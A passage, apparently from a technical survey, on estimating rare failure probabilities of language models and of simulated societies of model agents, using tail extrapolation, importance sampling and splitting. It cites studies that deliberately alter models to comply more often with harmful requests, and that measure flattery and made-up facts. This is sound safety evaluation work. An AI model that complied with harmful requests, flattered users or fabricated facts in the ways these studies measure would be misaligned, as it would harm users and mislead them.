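The researcher first chooses a fitting threshold, u, that is high but leaves enough runs above it to analyse. For each run whose severity R is above u, the *excess* is R − u. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for most continuous distributions in common use, the distribution of the excesses approaches a *generalised Pareto distribution* as u rises. The result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many kinds of quantity approach a normal distribution.

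The reason is that the limit must not depend on exactly where the threshold lies. If the excesses over a very high threshold have settled into a fixed shape, the excesses over an even higher one must have the same shape, apart from a change of scale. Only the generalised Pareto family has this property. For any severity r above u, it gives

P(R > r) = P(R > u) × (1 + ξ(r − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The *scale*, σ, sets how far runs typically go beyond the threshold, in the same units as severity. The *shape*, ξ, determines how quickly the tail thins out:

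- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum severity of u − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes P(R > u) × e^(−(r − u)/σ). This is an exponential tail, in which each further step of σ divides the probability by about 2.7.
- If ξ is positive, each further step of σ divides the probability by less than the step before.

To fit the distribution, researchers use the share of runs above u as P(R > u). They then usually choose σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the pair of values that makes the observed excesses most probable. For k excesses y₁, …, y_k and ξ other than 0, that pair maximises

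−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × sum of log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

If ξ is fixed at 0, the best value of σ is simply the average excess.

The theorem gives no rule for how high u has to be. It also requires a score that varies fairly smoothly, and a count of deaths among ten agents has too few possible values.

### Three shapes, three answers

Suppose 10% of runs exceed a severity of 0.5, σ is 0.1 and collapse begins at 1. The collapse threshold is then five steps of σ above the fitting threshold, and the estimate depends on ξ:

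| Shape ξ | Median severity of runs above 0.5 | Severity that 1 in 20 of those runs exceed | Estimated collapse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.31% |

The three tails differ clearly only in their most severe runs. About 20 of 200 runs exceed 0.5, so the choice between "impossible" and "once in 320 runs" depends on one or two of them. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of runs above 0.5. With 20 such runs and ξ near 0, the standard error is about 0.22, so a fitted value of 0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. Even with 1,000 runs, 100 of them above 0.5, the range would be about −0.2 to 0.2.

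Even if ξ were known to be exactly 0, the collapse probability would still be uncertain because σ is also uncertain. With 20 excesses, the standard error of σ is about 22%. Changing σ by one standard error moves the estimated collapse probability from 0.07% down to 0.016% or up to 0.17%.

Without any assumption about the tail, 200 intact runs give a 95% upper limit of 1.5%. All three estimates are far below that, and their extra precision comes from the formula assumed for the tail. The estimate of 0 is especially doubtful because it implies that collapse cannot happen.

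### Forecasting across queries to one model

The best-known use of this approach for language models is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who will send millions. For each test query, the paper measures the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows a particular harmful behaviour. It then forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

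The method first converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which can take any real value. It then plots each of the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fits a straight line, and extends the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries after release. A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method fixes ξ at 0 for the converted scores.

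In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful sentence, because they could compute this directly instead of sampling thousands of responses. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

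The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

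Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response contains the harmful sentence when each query gets one response. They extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, with an average error of about a factor of 20. In every test, the small and large sets came from the same distribution of queries, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

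### Why societies are harder to forecast

Queries to one model are close to ideal for this method, because one user's query does not change the response to another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write out the formula that depends on this independence:

P(highest of n elicitation probabilities > τ) = 1 − P(one elicitation probability ≤ τ)ⁿ.

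Predictions based on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests closely matched the worst case among the rest. The test was fairly easy, because the second group was little more than twice as large and the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both groups.

Separate runs of a society can also be independent, in which case the same formula holds for the worst of n runs. But the agents inside a run are not independent, so a 30-day run with 25 agents yields one severity score rather than one for each of its 750 agent-days. Jones and colleagues had at least 100 scores for each forecast, while GovSim and FRAIL had five runs per configuration.

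The scores also differ in that an elicitation probability directly measures the chance of the behaviour that the developer fears, whereas a society's severity score is a number that researchers constructed. A run that reaches 0.8 may not have been heading towards 1. Agents can respond to a shortage by cooperating, which stops it from growing, or by panicking, which speeds it up.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that a trend across prompts may reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in one scenario. Angell and colleagues estimated that an ordinary rewording of one request raised the probability of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Repeated runs of one configuration have no such variation in wording, so a straight tail across queries does not show that severity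 scores across those runs will have one.

### When the trend breaks before collapse

Extrapolation assumes that collapses belong to the same tail as the runs above the fitting threshold. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this assumption for single models by applying the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They derived the risk score from the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, and used 44 prompts for each forecast. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

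They trace such errors to several sources. One is noise in the ranking of the highest scores, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted to only ten of them. Another is curvature, because a tail heavier than exponential rises above the line and a lighter one falls below it. The most dangerous is a rare kind of input missing from the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an example of this last problem with a program that navigates small grids. About 0.15% of the grids contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A sample of 96 grids usually includes none with traps, while a set of 1,920 includes about three. When the sample has none, the line describes only the risk on safe grids, so the forecast for the larger set is too low.

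The same thing can happen in a society. In the earlier example with a severe scenario in 1% of runs, 100 randomly drawn runs have a 37% chance of including no severe one. Even a perfect fit to the ordinary runs would then miss about 90% of the collapse probability. Stratifying by scenario avoids this error for known scenarios, but not for a mechanism nobody has thought of, such as a quarrel that ends all trade in a society where every observed shortage came from bad harvests.

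Outcomes can also fall into separate clusters, with few runs in between. In the earlier GovSim example, the agents emptied the lake in a month that began with 40 of its 100 tons left. If severity is the share of the lake missing at the start of a month, the score jumps from 0.6 to 1. Runs of the mixed group that Curvo and colleagues tested also split between full survival and early collapse. A smooth curve fitted to the milder cluster gives no information about how many runs will land in the other one.

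A cap on the severity score causes a different error. If severity is the share of agents who have died, it can never exceed 1, and every extinction scores exactly 1. The generalised Pareto distribution is continuous, so it cannot represent many runs with the same score.

When scores flatten just below a cap, a straight-line forecast continues past the cap and is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this in three of four scores from ordinary and toxic conversations, though their follow-up check could not confirm the cause. A larger sample did not steadily improve the forecast for the offensive-word score, which was too low on average when fitted to 1,000 prompts and too high when fitted to 25,000.

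One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail fits the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But fine-tuning changes the configuration, which is a drawback for someone who wants the collapse probability of an existing society.

### Checking an extrapolation

The easiest check is to vary the fitting threshold. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, it holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). In the example with ξ = 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 should change σ from 0.1 to 0.12 and leave the collapse estimate at 0.31%. If ξ keeps increasing as the threshold rises, the true tail is heavier than in the first fit. Each increase in the threshold leaves fewer runs to fit, so some of the change in the estimates is only noise.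 Setting the threshold too low can make the forecast error larger. On one score, Schwarzer and Niekum's average forecast overshot by about six times as much when they fitted the top 500 values instead of the top 10.

A second check is to hold out the worst runs and predict how many there were. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs score above 0.5. The researcher fits the tail using only the runs between 0.5 and 0.8, with a method that accounts for the missing higher scores. Otherwise, the estimated tail would be too short. With σ at 0.1, the expected number of runs above 0.8 is about one if ξ is −0.2, five if it is 0, and nine or ten if it is 0.2. Finding twelve would be good evidence against an exponential tail. Passing the test supports the formula only up to the worst observed run, not from there to collapse.

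The most informative check of the extrapolation uses a configuration in which collapse is common enough to count. In WolfSociety, a researcher could raise the fraction of harmful agents. Suppose 40 of 200 such runs collapse and 60 of the intact ones exceed a severity of 0.5. The researcher sets the 40 collapses aside, fits the tail to the 60 severe runs, and finds σ = 0.25 and ξ = 0. The fitted tail predicts about nine collapses. Because 40 runs actually collapsed, severity must jump or accelerate somewhere before 1, and an extrapolation for the original society would probably also be too low. A prediction close to 40 would be encouraging, but the original society could still collapse in a way that adding harmful agents does not reproduce.

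To estimate how often a single model complies with harmful requests when compliance is rare, Pernice and Aranguri blend it with a less safety-trained version, measure compliance at blends where it is common, and extend the trend back to the original model. They report needing 30 times fewer samples than plain repetition. A similar method for societies would count collapses at several high fractions of harmful agents and extrapolate to the low fraction expected in use. It would not depend on a severity score, but it would need the collapse rate to follow a regular trend as the fraction falls. In WolfSociety, collapse goes from rare to frequent over a narrow range, which leaves few points for estimating that trend.

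## Importance sampling and the correction it needs

*Importance sampling* produces actual collapses to count, unlike extrapolation from milder runs. Researchers simulate a changed society in which collapse is more frequent, then multiply each collapse by a correction, called its *weight*, to estimate the probability of collapse in the original society. The method is right on average if researchers can calculate the weights exactly, but a few large weights can make a single estimate very noisy.

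### The estimator

Let p(τ) be the probability that the original society produces the trajectory τ, and q(τ) the probability that the changed society does. The weight of a run with that trajectory is

w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ).

If a trajectory is ten times as likely in the changed society, its weight is 0.1, so ten such runs count as one. After n runs of the changed society,

estimated collapse probability = (sum of the weights of all collapsed runs) / n.

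Intact runs add nothing to the sum but still count towards n.

To see why this works, let C(τ) be 1 if the trajectory ends in collapse and 0 otherwise. The average contribution of one run of the changed society is

sum over τ of q(τ) × (p(τ)/q(τ)) × C(τ) = sum over τ of p(τ) × C(τ).

The right-hand side is the collapse probability of the original society. The changed probabilities cancel, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many experiments.

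The cancellation requires q(τ) > 0 for every collapsing trajectory the original society can produce. This is the *coverage condition*. If the changed society can never produce some of those trajectories, their probability drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

In the ideal case, all collapsed runs have the same weight. Suppose the original society collapses in 0.1% of runs and the changed one in 20%, and each collapsed run has a weight of 0.005. Then 1,000 changed runs include about 200 collapses, and the estimate is 200 × 0.005 / 1,000, or 0.1%. Its relative error is about 6%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 250,000 runs for the same precision.

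Without the weights, the changed runs would be only a stress test, which can find failures but doesn't estimate their probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction.

### Which decisions enter the weight

The probability of a trajectory is a product with one factor for each random event in the run:

p(τ) = p(starting state) × product of p(decision | what the agent saw) × product of p(environment draw | current state).

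The changed society has a similar product. Any factor that is the same in both products cancels when we divide one by the other, which leaves

w(τ) = product over changed decisions of p(decision | what the agent saw) / q(decision | what the agent saw).

Suppose researchers make one of five fishers greedier and leave the other four alone. The four will see the greedy fisher's larger catches and may complain or catch more themselves. Their behaviour differs from a normal run, but they are still equally likely to give a particular reply to a particular prompt, so their factors cancel. The factors for the lake and the weather cancel too, and only the greedy fisher's decisions enter the weight.

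Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a conversation between a language model and a simulated user. The user's turns cancel, so the weight is a product over only the model's turns. They propose this as future work and do not test it.

### A bank run with 180 decisions

Each changed decision multiplies the weight by another ratio, and the product can vary enormously even when each ratio is close to 1. For example, FRAIL's bank run has 15 depositors and 12 rounds. Only depositors who still have money in the bank make a decision each round, so there are at most 180 decisions. The calculation below assumes that all 180 are made, as if everyone who withdrew immediately opened a new account. It also assumes that each decision is a withdrawal with probability 0.1, independent of the others.

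Researchers raise that probability to 0.2. A withdrawal then has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and a decision to stay has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. In the changed bank, the average ratio is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1,

and the average squared ratio is

0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 1.125² = 1.0625.

Because the decisions are independent, the mean squared weight of a run is 1.0625 raised to the power of the number of changed decisions. This is about 6 over the first 30 decisions (two rounds) and about 55,000 over all 180.

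The figure is so large because most runs have tiny weights and a few have huge ones. A typical run of the changed bank has 36 withdrawals and a weight of about 1/3,000. A run with 18 withdrawals, the average in the original bank, has a weight of about 740, but the changed bank has 18 or fewer withdrawals only about once in 4,300 runs.

The error of the estimate depends on where these weights fall, because only the weights of collapsed runs enter the sum:

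relative error = sqrt((mean of w² × C / (collapse probability)² − 1) / n),

where the mean is over runs of the changed society. The table below applies this formula to two invented rules for when the bank fails. Under the early rule, it fails if at least nine of the first 30 decisions are withdrawals. Those withdrawals force it to sell so many assets that it cannot pay everyone when the game ends, and later withdrawals make no difference. Under the slow rule, it fails if at least 36 of all 180 decisions are withdrawals.

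| Rule | Probability of failure | Decisions changed | Changed runs for 10% relative error | Plain runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20% | first 30 | 890 | 49,000 |
| Early | 0.20% | all 180 | 8.8 million | 49,000 |
| Slow | 0.0043% | all 180 | 460 | 2.3 million |

Under the early rule, changing only the first two rounds reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 55, but changing every round makes importance sampling about 180 times worse than plain Monte Carlo. The 150 later changes cause no additional failures, but they multiply the mean squared weight of the failed runs by about 8,900.

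The same 180 changes work very well under the slow rule. A failed run has at least 36 withdrawals, so its weight is at most about 1/3,000. All the huge weights belong to intact runs, which add nothing to the sum. The mean squared weight of 55,000 is therefore a reason for caution about the changed society as a whole, but it doesn't measure the error of the collapse estimate.

Researchers should usually change as few decisions as possible, and do so before the outcome is settled. In FRAIL, the outcome is often settled early. Fu and colleagues found that baseline bank runs moved towards insolvency from the opening rounds, and that 26 of the 29 baseline failures in debt rollover happened before the borrower's first assets matured. Early changes would be less useful for a society that fails through a slow build-up of debts or grudges, because the unchanged agents would have time to recover.

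This problem also occurs in conventional simulations. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, studied the probability that many random quantities all exceed a limit at once. They noted that it is easy to make an estimate unbiased but harder to keep its variance low. They showed that even with a standard change to the sampling distribution that is considered efficient in theory, the relative error can grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

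### Effective sample size

Researchers cannot calculate the true error as in the bank example, because they do not know the collapse probability. They can look at how uneven the observed weights are. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If all n weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. In the bank example, it would be about 160 for 1,000 runs with 30 changed decisions. With 180 changed decisions, its theoretical value is 0.02, but the formula can never give less than 1 when applied to a real sample. A real sample would also look better than it is because it would probably miss the rare runs with the largest weights.

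For a collapse probability, the more useful version includes only the collapsed runs. Suppose five changed runs collapse, four with a weight of 0.02 and one with a weight of 0.5. The effective number of collapses is then

0.58² / (4 × 0.02² + 0.5²) = 1.3.

One run supplies 86% of the estimate, so the experiment is hardly more informative than a single collapse. As with plain Monte Carlo, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 effective collapses, or somewhat fewer if a large share of the changed runs collapse.

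In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues divide the error into two parts. If r is the share of changed runs that collapse, and D is the variance of the collapsed runs' weights divided by the square of their average, then

(relative error)² = ((1 − r)/r + D/r) / n.

The first part is large when the changed society still rarely collapses, and the second is large when the weights of its collapsed runs are uneven. In the first row of the bank table, 13% of the changed runs collapse. The first part is 6.8 and the second is 2.1, so most of the remaining error comes from having too few collapsed runs. A stronger change would produce more of them but could also make their weights more uneven.

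A perfect change to the simulated society would multiply the probability of every collapsing trajectory by the same factor. Every run would then collapse and have the same weight, so one run would give the exact collapse probability. But researchers would already need to know that probability to build such a society, because the factor is one divided by it.

### Collapse by a route the change does not promote

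Changing a society to produce more collapses of one kind can make another kind rarer. Researchers who had seen Emergence World's violent Grok town but not the largely peaceful extinction of its GPT-5-mini town might make the agents more aggressive, and would then learn little about deaths from neglect.

Suppose a society has a 0.1% probability of collapsing through violence and the same probability of collapsing through neglect, for a total of 0.2%. In the changed society, 30% of runs collapse through violence, but only 0.001% collapse through neglect, because agents who fear robbery recharge early. The coverage condition still holds because collapse through neglect remains possible.

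In 1,000 changed runs, researchers would see about 300 violent collapses, each with a weight of about 1/300 if the weights are equal. The estimate would be 0.1%, half the true total, with an apparent relative error of 5%. There is a 99% chance that none of the runs would collapse through neglect. If one did, it would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 10%. The estimate is right on average only because these rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

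The effective number of collapses would not reveal the problem, because it is calculated only from the collapses that occurred. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the observed weights in their own method can look even while the sample misses whole groups of failures.

One safeguard is to simulate the original society in a random tenth of the runs. The probability of each trajectory is then 0.1 × p(τ) + 0.9 × q(τ). Each weight is p(τ) divided by this mixture, so no weight can exceed 10. In the example, a collapse through neglect would now raise the estimate to about 1% instead of 10%, but about 90% of such experiments would still include no collapse through neglect.

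When researchers know both routes, perhaps from stress tests or reports of earlier failures, they can include a second change that promotes neglect. Only the ordinary runs offer general protection against routes nobody has thought of. If 299 ordinary runs show no collapse of any other kind, the 95% upper confidence limit on the combined probability of those other kinds is about 1%. A claim that the *total* collapse probability is 0.1% therefore depends on the assumption that researchers know the main routes, even if they have measured the probability of each known route precisely.

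### Changes with exact weights

The easiest events to change are those the simulator draws itself, such as withdrawals in FRAIL, where each depositor reports only a percentage chance of withdrawing. This design suits importance sampling well, although Fu and colleagues did not use it for that purpose. They chose it partly to measure how strongly agents leaned towards withdrawing.

Researchers could change only the random draw that turns a model's report into an action. If a depositor reports a 10% chance of withdrawing and the simulator withdraws the money with 20% probability, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 after a withdrawal and 1.125 if the depositor stays. The text that led to the report came from an unchanged model, so its probability cancels. Researchers don't need to know that probability, so the method works even when a company hosts the model and reveals nothing about its internal calculations.

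The changed draw must give every action that the original draw allows a nonzero probability. If a depositor reports 10, the simulator must not raise the probability of withdrawal to 100%, because that would exclude the trajectories in which the depositor stays. Adding a withdrawal after a report of 0 doesn't help, because the original bank could never produce it and its weight is therefore zero. If a stable bank's depositors nearly always report 0, its rare failures probably begin when a model reports an unusual number, and changing the draws will not make such reports more frequent.

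The result also applies only to a society whose agents report probabilities. Agents that choose their actions directly may behave differently, and Fu and colleagues suggest comparing the two in later work.

Changing the starting conditions is just as simple. If researchers use the earlier 1% severe scenario in half of their runs, each severe run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, no matter how many messages the agents exchange afterwards. With only two scenarios, stratifying is usually better because it fixes the number of runs in each. But a single ratio also works for quantities that vary continuously and have no natural groups, such as the depth of a drought. As with stratifying, the estimate depends on knowing the original probabilities.

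### Free text and token probabilities

Messages, arguments and promises are harder to change, because their randomness comes from the language model itself. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To calculate the weight, researchers need the probability of every token in the message under both the original model and the changed one.

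Researchers can calculate the token probabilities needed for the weight when they run the models themselves. A company that hosts a model may provide them only for the few most likely tokens, or not at all. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and Angell and colleagues note that the weight must include the reasoning as well as the answer. If the company hides the reasoning, researchers cannot calculate that weight.

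Long simulations also contain many tokens. A CIVA run has about 190,000 output tokens. If researchers changed the model behind all of them, and the mean squared ratio were only 1.0001 per token, the mean squared weight of a run would be about 180 million. Changing one agent for a few messages would be far more practical.

Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the altered model close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, so any token the original could write remains possible. The other uses the altered model only for the first few tokens of an answer and then switches back to the original, which makes all later ratios exactly 1. In a society, researchers could similarly alter one agent for its first few decisions and then restore it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

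### From simulated driving to language models

Rare failures are hard to count, and hard to make more frequent in a sample, because there are few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues instead learned from related agents that failed more often. They used those failures to predict which situations were likely to make the agent under test fail, and tested it more often in those situations while keeping the estimates unbiased.

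In tests on a simulated humanoid body and simulated driving, the method found failures and estimated their rates several orders of magnitude faster than plain repetition, taking minutes to hours instead of days. Researchers could do something similar with agent societies by learning from weaker models whose societies collapse often. This could mislead them if the weaker models fail through violence while the stronger ones fail through neglect.

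Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to small language models. They drew the input text at random and estimated how often the model's most likely next token was a chosen target. The model was deterministic, so all the randomness came from the input, and the weight was the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

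"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways of making the target output more frequent. The first changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to promote the target. The second searches whole inputs by replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that promote the target only in combination. The paper also tests methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolate its tail.

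The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input. The target probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method had a compute budget of about 65,000 model evaluations. Plain sampling would usually have found no cases with that budget. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by extrapolation. Changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and exploring whole inputs worked better on the larger ones.

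Importance sampling can fail if the search never finds a case to count. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. ARC also notes that the experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, while the failures people worry about probably involve long texts or interaction with the outside world.

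### Savings on longer texts

Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole answers. They estimated how often a model would comply with each of 313 harmful requests, using an altered version of the model that complied more often. Across five openly available models, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

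A stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but also moved the altered model further from the original, which made the weights less even. The strongest alteration was therefore not always the best, so Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much mixing to use and when to switch back.

They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

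The comparison is less certain for the rarest answers. The plots exclude requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. If ten were harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the reference value could be wrong by a factor of two.

The blending method from the previous section beat importance sampling in its designers' test on one small model. Their version of importance sampling drew every answer from the fully altered model, without mixing or switching back, so it was more prone to extreme weights than Angell and colleagues' version.

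Yang and colleagues estimated even smaller probabilities, of about one in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate or measure independently, such as a particular word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Broadly, their method trains an altered copy of a model to make the event more frequent, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty depends partly on the effective sample size, so it grows when the importance weights become uneven.

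The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For single-word events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities below one in 10 million, 128 samples were usually enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. On average, plain sampling needed more than 800 times as much computation as importance sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the altered model.

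Training was not worthwhile for more common events. The table below shows how often GPT-2 Small produced three given words in order in a ten-token text. The target was for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
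| 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.42× |
| 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

For the most common event, importance sampling used one-twelfth as many samples as plain sampling but about 59 times as much computation. It used less computation only when the event was rarer than roughly one in 10,000. The savings were smaller when the three words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

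These results come from single models, and no published work appears to have applied importance sampling to a whole society of language-model agents. The cost of training is one reason for caution about copying the method. Yang and colleagues used 38,400 short texts for training alone for each single-word event. If a society needed as many training runs, they would cost about $40,000 at the earlier estimate of $1.03 per CIVA run, before any weighted runs. Plain Monte Carlo could use those 38,400 runs to estimate a collapse probability of 0.1% with a relative error of about 16%. Changing the simulator's own draws or the starting conditions requires no such training, so it is probably the better place to begin.

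## Splitting runs that come closer to collapse

*Splitting* devotes more computation to dangerous situations without changing how the society behaves. Researchers save runs that have moved closer to collapse, copy them, and continue each copy with fresh randomness. They don't need to know the probability of any token or action, so the method can also work with hosted models. They need a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run and a *progress score*, a number computed during a run that measures how close it is to collapse.

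### The algorithm and a worked example

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe a simple version for wireless networks, called fixed-level splitting. For a society of agents, the steps are:

1. Choose increasing levels of the progress score, with collapse as the last one.
2. Start M runs and follow each until it reaches the first level or the horizon. When a run reaches the level, save a *checkpoint*, which contains everything needed to continue from that moment.
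3. Record the share of runs that reached the level.
4. Draw M checkpoints at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats, and continue each with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or the horizon.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last level, then multiply the recorded shares.

The product estimates the collapse probability because a society has to pass every level on its way to collapse:

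collapse probability = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(collapse, given the level before it).

A run that collapses suddenly counts as having reached all the levels it skipped.

Suppose a fishery starts with 100 tons of fish, and the levels are 70 tons, 40 tons and collapse. Ten of 100 runs fall below 70 tons, and researchers save a checkpoint of each when it does. They run 100 continuations in total from those ten checkpoints, and ten of the continuations fall below 40 tons. They run another 100 continuations from checkpoints saved at that level, and ten of these collapse. The estimated probability of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

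The experiment simulates 300 paths, each either a new run or the continuation of a saved one. It uses no more compute than 300 full runs, and usually less, because continuations start partway through and many paths stop early when they reach the next level.

If p_k is the probability of reaching level k from the level before, and each level has M paths, then in the ideal case

relative error ≈ sqrt(sum over levels of (1 − p_k) / (p_k × M)).

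For the fishery, the relative standard error is sqrt(3 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 100)), or 52%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 3,700 runs for the same precision. With 300 plain runs, there is a 74% chance of seeing no collapse.

The number of levels matters less than one might expect, provided there are at least three. The table divides 300 paths equally between levels for a collapse probability of 0.1%:

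| Levels | Chance of passing each level | Paths per level | Ideal relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.1% | 300 | 182% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 150 | 64% |
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 52% |
| 4 | 18% | 75 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 60 | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 30 | 58% |

With too few paths, all of them can fail at the same level, which makes the estimate 0. If each of the three levels had only 20 paths and each path had a 10% chance of passing, this would happen in 32% of estimates.

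Reducing the ideal error to 10% would take 27 repetitions of the whole 300-path procedure, or at most 8,100 run-equivalents. At the earlier estimate of $1.03 per CIVA run, that is about $8,300, compared with $103,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

### Shared ancestry and error bars

The formula for the ideal error treats the paths at each level as independent, but the 100 continuations in the second stage of the example come from only ten checkpoints. If the checkpoints differ in ways that affect the outcome, these continuations provide less information than 100 independent paths would.

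Suppose one in ten of the states below 70 tons includes an agent that has decided to take everything it can, and the lake always falls below 40 tons from those states and always recovers from the rest. The average chance of falling below 40 tons is still 10%. But with ten checkpoints there is a 35% chance that none contains such an agent, in which case all 100 continuations recover and the estimate is 0. The relative error for this stage is about 99%, compared with 30% for 100 independent paths.

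More runs in the first stage would help, because they produce more distinct checkpoints. A lower first level would also help if the copies then diverged before the outcome was settled. Making more copies of the same ten checkpoints would hardly help.

Shared ancestry also makes error bars from a single repetition of the procedure unreliable. Two collapses in the last stage may descend from the same first-stage run, so researchers cannot treat them as independent observations. They should instead repeat the whole procedure from new starting runs and average the estimates. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the square root of the number of repetitions. With 20 repetitions and a relative error of 52% in each, the average has a relative error of about 12%.

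Repetitions that died out belong in the average as zeros. Leaving them out would make the estimate too high.

### Fixed levels, adaptive levels and weighted ensembles

Fixed-level splitting is easy to interpret because each level can correspond to a recognisable stage, such as a shortage or the first death. The estimate is unbiased if researchers choose the levels and the number of paths in advance, restore each checkpoint exactly and continue every copy independently.

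López and Azarbahram keep simulating a difficult level until a set number of paths, S, have succeeded. They calculate that this makes each estimated success rate too high by a relative amount of about (1 − p)/S, where p is the true success rate. With three levels and a 10% success rate at each, the final estimate would be about 30% too high on average if S = 10, and less than 3% too high if S = 100.

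*Adaptive multilevel splitting* chooses the levels during the experiment. Researchers rank the runs by the highest progress score each has reached, discard the lowest, and replace them with copies of the others, restarted from the moment they passed the discarded runs' best score. If each round discards the lowest 10 of 100 runs, then

estimated collapse probability = 0.9^(number of rounds) × share of the final runs that collapsed.

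A collapse probability of 0.1% would take about 66 rounds. Researchers don't have to guess where the difficult levels are, but they do have to handle ties. If severity is a count of dead agents and 40 runs share the lowest count, all 40 must be removed, and the factor for that round is 0.6. The idealised method is unbiased, but *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closely related adaptive method has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to the number of samples per level.

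A *weighted ensemble* redistributes runs at fixed times instead of when they reach a level. Each run carries a share of the total probability. At each checkpoint, researchers group the runs by progress score, copy runs in sparse groups, and remove some from crowded ones. The resulting runs in each group split its probability equally, so the group's total doesn't change. At the end, researchers add up the shares of the runs that collapsed.

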